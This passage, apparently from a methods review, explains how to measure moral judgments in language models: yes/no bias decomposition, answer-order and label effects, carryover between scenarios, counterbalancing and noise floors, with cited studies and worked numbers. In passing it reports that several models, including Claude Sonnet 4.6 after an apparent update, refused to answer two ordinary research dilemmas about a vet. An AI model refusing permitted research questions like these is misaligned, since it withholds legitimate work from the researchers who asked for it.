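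Himmelreich treats "should I" and "is it permissible" as equivalent questions, but someone can think an act permissible without recommending it. On the footbridge, GPT-4o-mini never said "yes" to "Should I push?" when the prompt described the scenario, but said "yes" in 92% of replies to the question about permissibility. This difference could reflect a coherent moral view or a habit of saying "yes", since the same model kept answering "Yes" on the trolley problem even after Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

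### The pull toward "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested for a habit of answering "no" by reversing the question. For example, a researcher could ask "Should Anna open the file?" in one call and "Should Anna leave the file closed?" in another. Someone who thinks she should open it answers "yes" and then "no". A model with the habit will answer "no" both times, which means Anna should leave the file closed according to the first answer and open it according to the second.

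In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. But with ordinary wording, "no" is often the answer that favors inaction, so a model that simply tends to answer "no" could appear to favor inaction. Their second study, with 490 people, found both tendencies among the models. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", and these models' decisions could change with the phrasing even when the physical action was the same. The human participants showed no bias toward "no".

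A model may tend to answer "no" for several reasons. It may favor the word itself, the last option (since "no" usually comes after "yes"), or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Repeating the question without changing it can't distinguish among these explanations, because "no" is still the last option and still rejects the proposal.

### Separating the stance from the pull

Huang (2026) presents a method for telling them apart in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. The July version concluded that leading models had no bias toward rejecting or affirming as such. Huang later tested more models, found such a bias in several of them, changed the conclusion, and retitled the paper *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

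The method starts with two forms of a question that differ in one factor. In the nurse example, one call asks "Do you approve of what Anna did?" and another asks "Do you oppose what Anna did?" Let p₁ be the probability that the model endorses her act by answering "yes" to the approve question, and p₂ the probability that it endorses her act by answering "no" to the oppose question. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

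pull = p₁ − p₂

The stance and the pull both range from −1 to 1. If p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.40, the stance is 0.80 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.20, which mildly favors Anna. The pull is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, toward "yes". A model that says "yes" to everything has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which gives a stance of 0 and a pull of 1.

The same formulas work when the model has to choose which of two cases is worse. Here p₁ is the probability that it picks the curious nurse as worse when she is case 1, and p₂ is the probability that it picks her when she is case 2. The stance measures how strongly the model tends to pick her, and the pull is a position effect toward case 1.

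In the approve and oppose questions, the pull of 0.40 mixes the word "yes" with the position in which it is printed. To separate them, the researcher runs both questions in both orders. The model might endorse Anna's act with these probabilities:

| Question | Options "yes or no" | Options "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of what Anna did? | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Do you oppose what Anna did? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

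With "yes or no", the word effect and the position effect both favor "yes", so they add up to 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. With "no or yes", they oppose each other, and the difference is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The word effect is the average of these two figures, 0.30, and the position effect is half the gap between them, 0.10. The stance is 0.20 in both columns.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, Huang obtained

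−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21

where −0.91 is the contrast with "yes" printed first, −0.70 is the pull toward the word "no", and −0.21 is the pull toward the last option. A contrast of −0.91 means that the model answered "no" to about 95% of the approve and oppose questions taken together, although consistent answers would split evenly. The exact figure is uncertain, because only 42.6% of the planned sets of four answers were complete and readable.

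### Attachment to a verdict

The −0.70 could still reflect either the word "no" or its meaning. Huang separated these by replacing the words with neutral labels. One version of the prompt says to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other versions swap the letters' meanings, their order, or both. Two questions, two letter assignments and two orders make eight forms. Averaging over them in different ways measures the preference for one letter (the label effect), for one position (the position effect), and for whichever letter means "yes" (the verdict effect).

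With letters, Sonnet 4.5's verdict effect was only +0.04. Its strong preference in the ordinary format was therefore for the word "no" and the last position, with little sign of a preference for rejecting. The +0.04 figure covers only 11 dilemmas because many of the model's answers were unusable.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its yes-no contrast was only −0.08, but its verdict effect with letters was +0.42, which means it chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time. The effect was nearly the same with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

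Another of Huang's tests makes it doubtful that a bias toward the word "no" cancelled this attachment in the ordinary format. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", and their meanings were swapped in half of the forms, Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29.

The size of the attachment also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang's main test changes one word, "approve" to "oppose". A second test rewords the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues did. There, Luna's verdict effect with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the confidence interval included zero. In the ordinary format, a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. The +0.42 therefore measures how Luna responds to the approve/oppose pair of questions, and it would be wrong to call the model agreeable in general.

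### Results for ten models

Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each, an action with better consequences conflicts with a moral rule, and choosing that action counts as endorsement. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning was requested, with about 1.35 million calls in total. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

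| Model and reasoning setting | Yes-no contrast | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict effect, letters A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
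| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Negative numbers in the yes-no columns indicate a bias toward "no" or toward the last option, while positive numbers in the verdict column indicate a bias toward the affirmative answer.

These biases don't follow release dates or developers closely enough for a standard correction. Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored "no", while Sonnet 5, from the same company, slightly favored "yes". A ranking of these models based on their answers to one yes-no question would partly reflect their biases toward particular words and positions.

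Seemingly neutral labels can also affect the verdict. With reasoning off, the size of Claude Opus 5's label effect was 0.32 with the letters A and B, but only 0.01 with the digits 1 and 2. The label pair is therefore worth varying too.

### Why close cases move most

These averages depend on the dilemmas. A model with a strong opinion about a case will express it in any format, whereas a nearly undecided model can be tipped by a small pull. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

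p₁ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₂ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang estimates from ratings, and m is the model's susceptibility to the format. The quantity s sets how sharply the verdict follows the stance. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces a nearly unanimous answer.

Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.4. For a dilemma with θ = 0, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the pull is 0.24. For a dilemma with θ = 0.8, they are 0.92 and 0.82, so the pull is only about 0.1.

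In a contrast pair, a constant bias does not necessarily disappear when one verdict is subtracted from the other. Let θ now measure the leaning toward "wrong", with the allergy check at 0 and curiosity at 0.8. In a format that pulls toward "wrong", the model condemns the allergy check with probability 0.62 and curiosity with probability 0.92, a gap of 0.30. In a format that pulls toward "acceptable", the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.82, a gap of 0.44. Anna's reason therefore appears to carry almost 50% more weight in the second format, although the model's stance on each vignette and its susceptibility are the same in both.

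The curve also explains why a small average pull can be ambiguous. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its fitted word susceptibility was only −0.03. This is fairly good evidence of resistance, though the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so a pull would be hard to detect on most of them. In the fit, its small average comes from two sizable effects in opposite directions.

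Huang tested the fitted values by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's results on ten new dilemmas before reading any of its binary answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have worked better. The curve helps explain why verdicts on close cases shift, but it can't yet be used to correct the verdict on a particular vignette.

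### What reasoning changes

When models actually reasoned at length before answering, the largest effects shrank. The yes-no contrast moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. The position and word effects did not always shrink together. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, its position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word effect stayed at about −0.15.

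Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 with reasoning set to none to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high one. The yes-no contrast would have hidden this improvement, because it hardly changed across the same settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-no contrast was +0.01 with reasoning set to none, +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one.

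Models may not reason even when a setting permits it. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven. A comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" means little unless the researcher checks how much reasoning took place.

### Ratings and free text

If the yes-no format distorts a model's answer, formats without "yes" and "no" should agree with each other and with the yes-no answer after correcting for the distortion. Huang tested this with ratings and free-text answers.

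The rating prompts asked how acceptable an action was on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Huang varied the scale, its direction and the wording, and asked about both the action and its alternative. Reversing the direction matters because a model biased toward high numbers would otherwise seem to approve of everything. Across these forms, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of that scale's two units in every configuration, so the format rarely obscured the difference between an act a model favored and one it opposed.

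In the free-text format, the model had to state in its own words what it would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models classified the replies. Both found a definite choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. Their few disagreements were about whether the model had made a choice at all. Huang also read the hardest cases and differed most from the two classifiers on that same question.

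Within each configuration, the free-text choices correlated with the ratings across dilemmas (median 0.87), and equally well with the stance from the balanced yes-no questions. This suggests that the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a single yes-no question can measure inaccurately. Agreement between formats doesn't show that those leanings are morally sound, because a model could repeat the same mistake in every format.

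### What counterbalancing removes and what it leaves

Counterbalancing means running each order or labelling equally often. In the nurse example, averaging over "acceptable or wrong" and "wrong or acceptable" largely removes the position effect from the estimated stance. A preference for the word "wrong" remains, because the word has the same meaning in both versions. To address that preference, the researcher has to change the words or use neutral labels and swap their meanings. If every question asks whether the act was wrong, a tendency to answer yes remains too, and to remove it the researcher also has to ask whether the act was acceptable.

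Averaging also can't restore information that a strong pull has hidden. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so its stance is 0 on every dilemma. An undecided model has p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and also a stance of 0. Reporting only the balanced average would make the two models look identical, but the pull is −1 for the first and 0 for the second. Refusals need their own count for a similar reason, as o3's answers about the footbridge show.

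Every reversal also assumes that the two forms are true opposites. Someone might neither approve of nor oppose what Anna did, and would honestly answer "no" to both questions. The formula would count this as a pull toward "no". Huang acknowledges that forced answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from a format effect. The free-text replies help distinguish them, because the models nearly always chose a course of action there even though they didn't have to.

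Researchers who compare models with people have a reason to use the same format for both, since different wording could itself change the answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, gave the models exactly the questions, options and scales that people had received, and examined format biases in supplementary tests. But the same wording can affect models and people differently. If a question biases a model toward "no" but doesn't affect people, as in Cheung and colleagues' second study, that bias becomes part of the measured difference between them. Running the reversed version on both groups would show how much of the difference comes from the question.

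## How earlier scenarios change later judgments

The order of the scenarios can vary independently of the order of the answer options. When a researcher presents the nurse pair sequentially, the model can judge the allergy-check scenario before or after the curiosity scenario, and the options can read "acceptable or wrong" or "wrong or acceptable", which makes four versions. If the researcher alternates the options but always shows the allergy-check scenario first, the model will always have judged that scenario before it judges the curiosity scenario.

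Carryover is a change in a later verdict caused by an earlier case. Psychologists and philosophers studied it in people first, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

### Order effects in people

The best-known example uses two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one, either by pulling a lever or by pushing someone off a footbridge. Most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing, but people are less willing to accept pulling the lever if they have just judged the footbridge case.

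Some philosophers doubted that such findings applied to them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, their "expertise defense" was that the experiments had almost always tested laypeople, so they didn't show that trained philosophers were equally unreliable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether earlier scenarios change later judgments by giving moral scenarios in varying orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia. Some scenarios concerned the difference between intended harm and side effects (the doctrine of double effect) or between acting and failing to act, which Cushman, Young and Hauser had also tested. Others concerned moral luck, where chance makes one of two equally careless people cause more harm.

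The order effects were about the same size in all three groups. The order of the scenarios also substantially affected whether the philosophers said they endorsed the general principles behind them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that giving philosophers time to reflect did not reduce the effects of order or description on their judgments. They used trolley cases and a version of the "Asian disease" problem, which describes the same choice between a certain and a risky program in terms of either lives saved or deaths. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. They also report that the effects were no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, who said they had held a stable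 opinion before the experiment, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

This is good evidence that an earlier case can change judgments about even a familiar dilemma. The trolley problem presumably appears many times in a language model's training data, but that is no reason to skip testing whether earlier scenarios change the model's judgment of it.

### Why the influence can run one way

People judge the lever case differently if they have judged the footbridge case first, but judging the lever case first has little or no effect on their footbridge verdicts. If people were only trying to be consistent, we would expect some influence in both directions.

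Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer Effects Between Moral Dilemmas*, attribute the asymmetry to how each act produces its results. Pulling the lever has two separate effects, saving the five and killing the one, so a person can concentrate on the rescue and give less attention to the death. Pushing has a single chain of effects, in which harming the victim brings about the rescue, so nobody can consider the rescue without the harm.

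Someone who sees the footbridge case first therefore has in mind the route from the act to the victim. The lever case also contains such a route, and noticing it makes pulling the lever look worse. Someone who sees the lever case first has in mind the separate route to the rescue, which has no counterpart in the footbridge case. On this theory, one case influences another only if the part it highlights has a counterpart in the second case and people would ordinarily judge the two cases quite differently.

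In the nurse pair, the curiosity vignette highlights the intrusion on the patient, which is also present in the allergy check. The allergy check highlights a medical benefit that the curiosity vignette lacks. If the theory applied to this pair, reading the curiosity vignette first would change the verdict on the allergy check more than reading the allergy check first would change the verdict on the curiosity vignette. It is unclear whether the theory applies to language models, because they may respond to the earlier text for different reasons.

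### Error or updating

The argument that order effects reveal unreliable judgment is that the order in which someone hears about two acts has no bearing on whether either act is wrong. A verdict that changes with the order therefore depends on something irrelevant.

Horne, Powell and Spino (2013), in *Belief Updating in Moral Dilemmas*, reject the last step, arguing that people learn something from considering a case. In two experiments, judging the footbridge case weakened people's belief in the importance of saving lives, while judging the lever case hardly changed it. A person who holds that belief less firmly has a reason to be less sure that pulling the lever is right.

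In *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) draw a distinction that most of the dispute depends on. In an *updating effect*, a person judges the lever case differently after considering the footbridge case than before. In an *ordering effect*, people who have considered both cases still disagree because they met them in a different sequence. The usual experiment asks about each case as soon as it appears, so it compares people who have considered one case with people who have considered two. Any difference it finds between them is an updating effect, which Horne and Livengood see nothing wrong with in itself. They argue that if every judgment that depended on what came before were unreliable, memory, perception and testimony would be unreliable too.

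A made-up case like the footbridge story gives the reader no facts about the lever, so it's unclear what the reader learns from it. The best answer is that people can discover what they think by considering examples, as when a counterexample makes someone give up a general rule.

Even so, updating can't excuse every shift. Suppose Maria gives odds of 4 to 1 to the principle that saving the larger number can justify killing someone. Judging the push wrong divides the odds by 4, and judging the lever acceptable doubles them. She ends at

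4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2

in either order, because multiplication gives the same result whichever factor comes first. Now suppose that starting with the footbridge makes her judge the lever *wrong* as well, and that this verdict halves the odds. She then ends at 4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2. Her confidence in the principle is 67% in one sequence and 33% in the other. She updated correctly on her own verdicts both times, but the verdicts themselves depended on the sequence, which is what the critics were complaining about.

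The finding about principles in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment is therefore more troubling than the shifts on single cases. The philosophers' answers about the principles differed with the order of the scenarios, and updating alone doesn't easily explain this, because they had all judged the same scenarios by then.

A researcher could use the nurse pair to test the two explanations. Suppose a reader judges the allergy check more harshly after reading the curiosity vignette. She might say that the vignette made her notice the patient's privacy, which she had overlooked. If so, another reader who judges the allergy check first and then reads the curiosity vignette should become harsher when asked about the allergy check again. If she stays lenient, starting with the allergy check had an effect that the curiosity vignette didn't correct, although she may also just be reluctant to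 contradict herself. The researcher could also replace the curiosity vignette with an unrelated wrong, such as a driver taking someone's parking space. If that makes the allergy check look equally bad, the reader was not learning about privacy.

### How carryover arises in a model

Just as a person remembers the first case when judging the second, a model still has the first vignette and its own reply in its context, and either can influence its judgment of the second. The reply may set a standard for what counts as "wrong", or it may only make the same word more likely to appear again. Two similar vignettes in a row also suggest that someone is testing the difference between them.

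A model may also carry facts over from the earlier vignette. If both vignettes name the nurse Anna, the model may read the second as another act by the same person, who now has a history of opening files without permission. Giving the second nurse a different name prevents this, but researchers then need to check whether the new name affects the judgment.

To separate the influence of the first vignette from the influence of the first reply, write A for the allergy vignette, B for the curiosity vignette and a for the reply to A. Then

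P(B wrong | A came first) = Σ P(a | A) × P(B wrong | A, a, B),

summed over the possible replies. Suppose the model calls the allergy check acceptable in 77% of conversations and then condemns curiosity with probability 0.80. In the other 23% it calls the allergy check wrong and then condemns curiosity with probability 0.98. The total is 0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.98, or about 0.84.

If the model also condemns curiosity with probability 0.84 in a separate call, the averages show no carryover, even though the first reply changes the probability of the second verdict by 18 percentage points. An experimenter can detect this effect by inserting each possible first reply in half of the runs. An inserted reply affects the model in the same way as an identical one it generated, as long as the rest of the text is the same and no hidden reasoning carries over from the earlier turn. There is no real equivalent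 for human participants, because they know what they answered.

### Eighteen transplant cases in one conversation

No published experiment seems to have given language models the lever and footbridge cases in both orders, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with people. The closest evidence is a comparison of long conversations with fresh calls.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, but has stopped and has the same prospects as A. The model can choose A, choose B or decide randomly, and then rates statements about fairness, responsibility and fault. To imitate a human participant, the researchers kept the whole session in one conversation of 18 cases, which combined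 three habits with six versions of what the patients knew about the risk.

In these conversations, the 19 model configurations together chose randomly in 83% of cases. Hosseini and colleagues then reran all of them, asking each question in a separate call that contained the full scenario but no other questions, answers or scenarios. The share of random choices fell to 64%, and the shares for both patients rose.

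The researchers conclude that the conversation format neither created nor inflated their main patterns. It doesn't seem to have created the preference for random choice, which was still by far the most common answer in fresh calls. The claim that it didn't inflate this preference is harder to accept. In the human study used for comparison, 67.6% of participants chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, which leaves about 29% for random choice. The models exceeded that by 54 percentage points in the long conversations and by 35 in fresh calls, so about a third of the larger gap depended on the format. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the human participants also judged several cases in a row, so the long conversation is the closer match. But the human figure may then include carryover from earlier cases too, and there is no reason to assume that this effect is the same size in humans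 as in the models.

Earlier scenarios may not account for the whole drop, because the rerun also removed the other questions about the same scenario. In the prompts that Hosseini and colleagues print, the allocation question appears in the same message as the statement that it would be *unfair* to decide on the basis of Patient B's smoking. That statement could easily nudge a model toward a random choice. A third condition, with one scenario per conversation and all its questions together, would show how much of the drop came from the earlier scenarios.

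The ratings also changed. The average absolute change was 0.44 points on the five-point scale, which was used in a related set of eight cases, and 0.56 points on the seven-point scale. The average signed change on the seven-point questions was only −0.04, because some models' ratings rose on a question while others' fell. The average over all models would therefore suggest, wrongly, that the format made no difference to the ratings.

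Of 130 comparisons between the two formats, each for one model and one question, 72% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The exact share is less certain than it looks, because 180 answers from ten conversations are not independent if each one can influence the next.

### Question order in the "Bayesian hypocrisy" study

In a second experiment from 2026, Vitali and Banaji (*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*) varied the order of something other than the scenarios. They report that this order affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o but not human participants. The experiment therefore doesn't directly compare how scenario order affects models and people.

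The experiment builds on work by Cao and colleagues (2019), who found that people use statistics about men and women in their own estimates and then condemn others for doing so. In the main test, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimates the chance that the man is the pilot (the prior). It is then told that one of them spoke with air traffic control and estimates again (the posterior). It also estimates how many pilots and how many flight attendants speak with air traffic control (the likelihoods). After some filler tasks, the model is given a second scenario, in which "Person X" hears that a man and a woman have each performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. The model rates that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

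The pilot scenario always came first. Vitali and Banaji varied whether the likelihood questions came before or after the other probability questions. They also varied whether the man or the woman came first in the doctor scenario, changing the wording of Person X's statement with the order. An earlier experiment used the same probability questions with a doctor and a nurse. The table gives each effect's size on a scale where 0 means the answers did not differ systematically between the two versions, and 1 means every answer in one version was higher than every answer in the other.

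| What changed, and which answer was compared | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods first or last: chance of being the doctor | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Likelihoods first or last: chance of being the pilot | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Likelihoods first or last: rating of Person X | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Man or woman first, with new wording: rating of Person X | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

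People showed an order effect in the doctor-and-nurse experiment. They did not show one in the pilot scenario or in a pilot study about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, where putting the woman first changed both models' ratings of Person X but not people's.

In the first two rows, an earlier answer had a large effect on a later one. This is a form of carryover, but it affected probability estimates, while the order of the likelihood questions barely changed the ratings of Person X. This is weak evidence that Claude's ratings are stable, because Claude always gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness. GPT-4o's 0.46 in the last row could come from the order of the man and the woman, the new wording, or both.

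Some of this carryover was also reasonable. Both models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies a 100% chance that a person who performed surgery is the doctor. Claude gave that answer in all 210 conversations when the likelihood questions came first, but its median was 95% when they came last. Answering the likelihood questions first made Claude's later answer more consistent with its own estimates, which is the kind of shift that Horne and Livengood would defend. GPT-4o's median moved the other way, from 99% when the likelihood questions came last to 95% when they came first, although its estimates also implied 100%.

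Two of the experiments allow a rough comparison of judgments with and without an earlier scenario. People who judged Person X without the pilot scenario gave an average rating of 2.28, while a different group who judged Person X after the pilot scenario averaged 3.29. GPT-4o's average rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and Claude's went from 1.00 to 1.01. People may have been more lenient because they had just made a similar estimate themselves. If so, the earlier scenario affected them more than it affected either model. However, Vitali and Banaji did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the difference between the human groups could have other causes. Both models are also well over a year old.

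### Calculating the carryover

The usual response to order effects is counterbalancing, which here means averaging equally over conversations that start with A and conversations that start with B. Suppose a model rates how wrong each nurse acted, from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| | Allergy check (A) | Curiosity (B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| B first | 25 | 70 | 45 |
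| Average of both orders | 32.5 | 75 | 42.5 |
| First answers only | 40 | 70 | 30 |

The model's first answers, given when it has seen only one vignette, differ by 30 points. The counterbalanced averages differ by 42.5 points, so carryover accounts for over a quarter of the apparent effect of the nurse's reason.

To see why averaging didn't remove it, calculate the carryover for each vignette. The allergy check goes from 40 when it comes first to 25 when it comes second, a change of −15. Curiosity goes from 70 to 80, a change of +10. If c(A) and c(B) stand for these changes, then

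difference of averages = difference of first answers + (c(B) − c(A)) / 2

which here is 30 + (10 + 15) / 2 = 42.5. The last term disappears only when the two changes are equal. If the model rated whatever came second 10 points more harshly, both averages would rise by 5 and the difference would stay at 30. In the example each vignette instead pushes the other away, so the curious nurse looks worse after the careful one and the careful nurse looks better after the curious one. Averaging the two orders preserves that contrast.

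Carryover can also shrink the difference. If each vignette pulled the other's rating 10 points toward its own, the allergy check would rise from 40 to 50 when it came after curiosity, and curiosity would fall from 70 to 60 when it came after the allergy check. Averaged across the two orders, the ratings would be 45 and 65, only 20 points apart. If only one vignette affects the other, as with the footbridge and the lever, averaging the two orders leaves half of that effect in the result. For example, if the allergy check rose by 20 points after curiosity and nothing else changed, the difference would fall from 30 to 20.

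So a counterbalanced experiment should report the first answers and the two changes as well as the averages. This requires no extra calls, because the first turn of each conversation already presents a vignette on its own. Whether 30 or 42.5 is the better figure depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the model judges a case alone or with another to compare it to.

Full counterbalancing becomes impossible as the number of scenarios grows. Two vignettes have only two possible orders, but the 18 transplant cases have about 6.4 quadrillion. Researchers can put each case in each position equally often, but the cases that come before it will still vary. To measure how a model judges each case alone, researchers can avoid carryover by using a fresh call for every case.

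## How much answers vary when the question stays the same

Running each case in a fresh call keeps one case from influencing another, but the model may still answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that samples its words can judge Anna's curiosity wrong in one call and acceptable in the next. A researcher who sees the verdict change between vignettes A and B therefore needs to know how often it changes when vignette B is simply repeated.

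### Four sources of variation

Suppose one team finds that a model condemns the curious nurse 30 percentage points more often than the careful one, and another team, testing the same idea, finds a gap of 15 points. The results could differ for four kinds of reason:

| Source | What differs between the studies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only the random choice of tokens | More calls |
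| Question form | Wording, option order, labels or scale | More forms |
| Scenarios | Nurses and medical files in one, teachers and exam papers in the other | More scenarios |
| Model version or settings | An update, the temperature, the amount of reasoning | More versions and settings, or a claim about only one |

If these sources simply add up, an average over S scenarios, F forms, V versions and R repeats of each combination has the variance

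σ²(scenario)/S + σ²(form)/F + σ²(version)/V + σ²(sampling)/(S × F × V × R)

The number of repeats, R, appears only in the last term. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 makes that term tiny and leaves the other three unchanged. The formula ignores the fact that a wording can affect one scenario more than another, but extra repeats don't remove that variation either. A researcher who makes a claim only about one version, or only about the scenarios tested, can drop the corresponding term.

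A company can alter a model without renaming it, so Scherrer and colleagues recorded the time of every query. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about a vet between two rounds of data collection. The refusals also depended on the reasoning setting. With reasoning off or at the low setting, the model refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about those dilemmas, but with a manual reasoning budget it refused none.

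Answers can also depend on how requests reach the model. Huang first accessed Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added its own context to each request. The resulting stances differed from those obtained directly by an average of 0.335 on the scale from −1 to 1. Repeating the questions through the same client would not have revealed this problem. A similar check for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a difference of only 0.055.

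### The noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which a model's verdict changes when nothing in the prompt has changed. If a model answers "wrong" with probability p, two calls disagree when one gives "wrong" and the other "acceptable", in either order, so

noise floor = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A model that picks one of two verdicts 90% of the time will give different verdicts in 18% of cases when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). If a researcher renames the nurse in a scenario, asks once with each name and finds that 18% of the model's verdicts flip, the change of name has had no detectable effect.

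Asking the model the same question more times gives a more precise estimate of how much its answers vary at a given setting, but doesn't make single answers vary less. It also lets the researcher compare how often the model answers "wrong" instead of comparing individual verdicts.

Temperature changes the floor, the rate at which two answers to the same question disagree. Suppose the verdict depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model picks "wrong" with probability 0.7 and "acceptable" with probability 0.3. The floor is then 42%. At temperature 0.4 the probabilities become about 0.89 and 0.11, and the floor falls to 19%, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same. A floor measured at one temperature doesn't apply to an experiment run at another.

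The direction of the flips is also informative. For the nurse pair with a 0.23 chance of "wrong" for the allergy check and 0.84 for curiosity, single draws give "wrong" for curiosity alone in 0.77 × 0.84, or about 65%, of pairs, and for the allergy check alone in 0.23 × 0.16, or about 4%. The total flip rate, which includes noise, is 68%. The difference between the two directions is 61 points, the same as the difference between 0.84 and 0.23, because random flips in opposite directions cancel on average. The total flip rate alone doesn't show this difference.

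### Uncertain answers and inconsistent ones

Scherrer and colleagues developed an early method for distinguishing a model that is undecided from one that merely reacts to wording. Their six forms of each question combined three templates with both orders of the two actions. For each form they calculated the entropy of the action probabilities p, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

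Entropy is 0 when the model always picks the same action, about 0.47 for a 90/10 split, and 1 for an even split. They then calculated two figures over the six forms. The first is the average entropy within a form. The second, question-form consistency, equals 1 minus the average divergence between each form's answers and the overall answers. With these definitions,

entropy of the overall answers = average entropy within a form + (1 − consistency)

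Two invented models show what this separates. Both answer "wrong" half the time over all six forms, so both have an overall entropy of 1:

| Model | Answers | Average entropy within a form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50/50 in every form | 1 | 1 |
| Led by the form | Always "wrong" in three forms, always "acceptable" in three | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who used only one form of the question would conclude that the second model was perfectly certain, and repeating that form a thousand times would seem to confirm it.

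Both patterns appeared among the 28 models. On 687 scenarios with an obviously better action, three small OpenAI models looked uncertain overall because their answers changed with the template and the order of the actions, but they were fairly certain within a single form. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were uncertain in every form. On 680 ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as one might hope, but a few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences. The method is still usable, though these models are long obsolete.

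Measuring inconsistency between forms requires enough calls per form. With ten answers per form, a model that has a 50% chance of answering "wrong" in all six forms might still give that answer six times in one form and four in another. These chance differences alone produce an apparent inconsistency of about 0.06. Extra repeats help here because they reduce sampling error that would otherwise look like an effect of wording.

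### Edited dilemmas from Reddit

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva measured both a noise floor and the effects of several kinds of edit. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B either blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Each model judged each original post three times at temperature 0.4, and its most common verdict became the reference.

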